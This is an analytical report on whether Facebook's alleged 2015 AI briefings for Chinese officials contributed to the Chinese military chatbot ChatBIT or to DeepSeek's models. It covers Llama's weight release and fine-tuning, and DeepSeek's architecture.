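If the briefings took place, they probably contributed little to the Chinese AI models that Wynn-Williams connects with them. Chinese military researchers have adapted Llama, but they could do so because Meta released the model in 2023, regardless of what Facebook engineers had told officials eight years earlier. DeepSeek's best-known models are not versions of Llama. The briefings are more likely to have helped with censorship and surveillance, where engineers could have given practical advice on recognising faces and images, but there is no public record of what the engineers said.

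### The "straight line"

Roll Call's *Whistleblower*, a report on the hearing, suggests that Wynn-Williams's "straight line" ends at ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot that Reuters had described in November 2024. She didn't spell out how the briefings led there. For them to have caused it, something like this must have happened:

1. Facebook engineers taught Chinese officials about AI from about 2015. Wynn-Williams swore that they did, but no record of a session is public.
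2. The officials passed the lessons on to people who build AI. There is no public evidence for this, and the officials whom Facebook is known to have met worked on censorship and propaganda.
3. Those people learned something they could not have got from published research, and it was still useful in the 2020s. There is no public evidence for this either.
4. Meta released Llama in February 2023. This is well documented, but it has no known connection with the briefings, and Facebook had given up on entering China by 2019.
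5. Chinese military researchers adapted Llama. They have described this in their own papers.

She may have meant, more loosely, that Meta has a habit of letting China have valuable technology. The briefings and Llama would then be two examples of the same fault, and neither would have caused the other. Even that comparison is strained, because by her account the briefings were a private favour to one government, whereas Meta offered Llama to the world and prohibited military use.

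### Adapting Llama without a briefing

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on an enormous amount of text. Training is the expensive part of building a model. Meta at first gave Llama's weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them online within about a week. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download its weights.

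People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want it to do. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a fine-tuning method that Chinese military researchers have used. They add small sets of new numbers to the model's existing layers and train those, which takes less computing power than retraining the whole model.

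Meta's terms rule out military uses, but the company can't watch what people do with a copy of a model or take it back. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, makes the same point about enforcement, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers".

Llama's release is therefore enough to explain the military versions. Chinese researchers could have downloaded and fine-tuned the model even if Facebook had never sent an engineer to Beijing, and no briefing from 2015 would have given them a copy if Meta had kept it private.

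### What ChatBIT is

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), traced ChatBIT to a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Two worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the others came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The six wanted a model that could help with open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material, because existing models made up too many of their answers.

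*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Reuters and Cheung both call this model Llama 2, but Cheung also writes that Meta introduced it in a February 2023 paper, which fits only the first Llama. ChatBIT was therefore most likely built on the original Llama, which was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper came out.

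The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, an American chatbot also fine-tuned from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE, which both measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues should match military wording better than a general chatbot does, so these small margins are weak evidence that an analyst could rely on ChatBIT. Cheung describes a more telling example, in which ChatBIT correctly explained what the US Army Research Laboratory does and Vicuna got it wrong, but the researchers chose that example themselves.

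Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4. That figure seems to come from an early estimate of Vicuna's quality, not from a test of ChatBIT against OpenAI's model. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether it was in service. They wrote that they hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

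Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most models. Pineau had reason to doubt the results, but her comparison is misleading. Fine-tuning Llama works with so little data because it builds on what the model already learned in training that Meta paid for.

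Dawn's longer version of the story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), adds a statement in which Meta called the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. That is a fair point about ChatBIT, but other Chinese teams were using Llama too. Cheung found that researchers at the arms maker NORINCO were exploring Llama 2 for simulated forces in military exercises, and others were studying Llama for police work in Zhejiang province.

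Wynn-Williams told Grassley that Chinese researchers had used Llama "for AI weapons". The closest example is a project at the state aircraft maker AVIC. In its simulations, Llama 2 chose the settings for jamming an enemy's radar while a second AI system made quick adjustments. According to Cheung, this raised the score for the jamming strategy by about 25 to 31 per cent. The project is clearly military research, but these simulations are far from a working weapon.

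### Does DeepSeek depend on Llama?

Lima-Strong's transcript records three versions of Wynn-Williams's claim about DeepSeek, which differ in strength. In her opening statement, she said Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. She told Grassley that it was "part of what powers DeepSeek", and told Hawley that press reports had described DeepSeek's model as partly based on Llama. DeepSeek's own papers give her claim some support for the company's early work, but very little for the models that made it famous in January 2025.

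DeepSeek did borrow from Llama at first. *DeepSeek LLM*, a paper from January 2024, states that the detailed design of the company's first general language model largely followed Llama's. But DeepSeek trained the model's weights from scratch, on two trillion tokens, and Meta had published Llama's design for anybody to read. Meta had itself borrowed Llama's method of tracking word order from researchers at a company in Shenzhen, who published it in 2021.

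By December 2024, DeepSeek had moved to a quite different design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many specialised parts, only some of which work on any one token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, whereas the Llama models of that period used all of theirs. V3 also handles earlier text more efficiently, with a technique that DeepSeek had tested in its previous model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts approach through Google's GShard, from 2020, and Mixtral, a French model from January 2024, a history that does not include Meta.

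DeepSeek then used V3's base version to make R1, the model that caused most of the excitement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving the model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting them right. During this training, a first version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition to solving 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek didn't need Llama for any of this.

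DeepSeek acknowledges one possible American contribution. It says V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Outsiders can't inspect the data, and DeepSeek has an obvious interest in playing down any copying. The design is easier to check because DeepSeek published the weights. A developer could not turn a Llama model into V3 by ordinary fine-tuning.

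At the end of the process, DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models, two of which started as Llama and four as Qwen, a Chinese family of models from Alibaba. DeepSeek did build the two Llama-based models on Meta's weights, and it gave them names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which may have encouraged the belief that R1 itself comes from Llama. But the Llama-based models gained their new reasoning ability from R1.

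Even if DeepSeek had relied much more on Llama, that would not have supported the "straight line" argument, because like ChatBIT's makers, it could get Llama without meeting anyone from Facebook.

### What could engineers have taught in 2015?

The briefings might still have helped Chinese AI in some way unrelated to Llama. That depends on how much Facebook's engineers knew beyond what they and their competitors had already published.

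Facial recognition is the best test, because Wynn-Williams named it as a subject of the briefings. In 2014, Facebook's researchers published an explanation of how their system, DeepFace, works. It finds a face in a photo, uses a three-dimensional model to turn the face to the front, and runs the result through a neural network that converts it to a list of numbers. It then compares two faces by comparing their numbers. On a standard test of whether two photos show the same person, DeepFace was right 97.35 per cent of the time, just below the human score of about 97.5 per cent.

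Researchers who had already improved on that paper's result could have explained it to Chinese officials. Later in 2014, Yi Sun, Xiaogang Wang and Xiaoou Tang, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reported 99.15 per cent on the same test. That year Tang also co-founded SenseTime, which became one of China's largest facial-recognition companies. A general talk on facial recognition by a Facebook engineer in 2015 would have added very little.

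Facebook also published data centre designs when it launched the Open Compute Project in 2011. They covered its servers and the power and cooling systems of its data centre in Oregon. An engineer could have helped Chinese visitors to understand these designs, which were already public.

In image recognition more broadly, researchers in Beijing were doing some of the world's best work. In December 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory there published a way to train much deeper neural networks by adding shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. Their system won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 3.57 per cent. One of the four, Kaiming He, joined Facebook the next year, and another, Jian Sun, went to Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company. China therefore had a much better source of expertise than visits from Facebook.

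William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much for the United States to shut China out. If so, the briefings were one small channel among many for AI knowledge to reach China.

The briefings are even less likely to have contributed to language models. Llama and DeepSeek's models both use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in June 2017, the year Wynn-Williams left Facebook. Engineers could not have explained the transformer in 2015 because it did not exist yet, and Google had already published it by the time they could.

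Still, published papers leave out a lot of practical knowledge. DeepFace's developers trained it on 4.4 million labelled photos of Facebook users but did not release the photos, and Facebook ran face recognition on a scale that few others could match. Its engineers would have known which kinds of pictures fooled the software, what confidence threshold to set, and how to process large numbers of new uploads efficiently. They might have learned this over years of mistakes and been able to explain it in an afternoon. In Wynn-Williams's account, officials went through "every aspect" of the products and tested the censorship tool, which would have given the company ample opportunity to offer such advice.

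This is the best argument that the briefings mattered, and no one can refute it without knowing what the engineers said. But it supports a narrower claim than Wynn-Williams's. Tips on filtering images would have been most useful to censors, and perhaps to the police, and much less useful to a laboratory building language models in 2023, because the methods had changed so much.

The briefings might also have convinced officials that AI deserved more money. China's government published a national AI plan in July 2017, but nothing links the plan to Facebook. By then the government had far more public reasons to be impressed by AI, such as the victory of Google's AlphaGo program over a champion Go player in March 2016.

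### Would Meta gain from a strong Chinese rival?

When Hawley asked why Facebook would want to help China with AI, Wynn-Williams answered partly by describing how Meta could now benefit from Chinese competition. AI companies disagree about whether to release their models openly, and national security is one of the main issues in that dispute. She said there was "a lot of money on the line". If a Chinese open model becomes a serious threat, she argued, Meta can tell Washington that America has to win this contest and that Meta is "the American open source option". Hawley added that Llama was the only other major American open model, and Wynn-Williams agreed that DeepSeek's rise could put Meta in "a very strong position".

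This is a plausible account of how Meta could benefit from DeepSeek, but companies often benefit from things they did nothing to cause. It also leaves out the harm to Meta, since a developer who wants a free model can choose DeepSeek over Llama.

Wynn-Williams predicted Meta's later arguments fairly well. In July 2026, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that banning advanced Chinese AI would not be "an effective solution", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models* (2026). In August he announced in an essay that Meta would openly release Muse Spark 1.2, one of its most powerful models. He wrote that American open models should be "the best globally", and that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced more restrictions on training data, which he wanted Washington to reduce. International Business Times' *Meta Shares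 Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) quotes the essay.

Zuckerberg was therefore using Chinese competition to argue for rules that would suit Meta, much as Wynn-Williams had suggested. His opposition to a ban also fits her theory, because a ban would weaken the rival that makes his argument persuasive. But a company that sincerely believed in open models would probably take the same position, and Zuckerberg would have had the same commercial reasons for it even if Facebook had never briefed Chinese officials.
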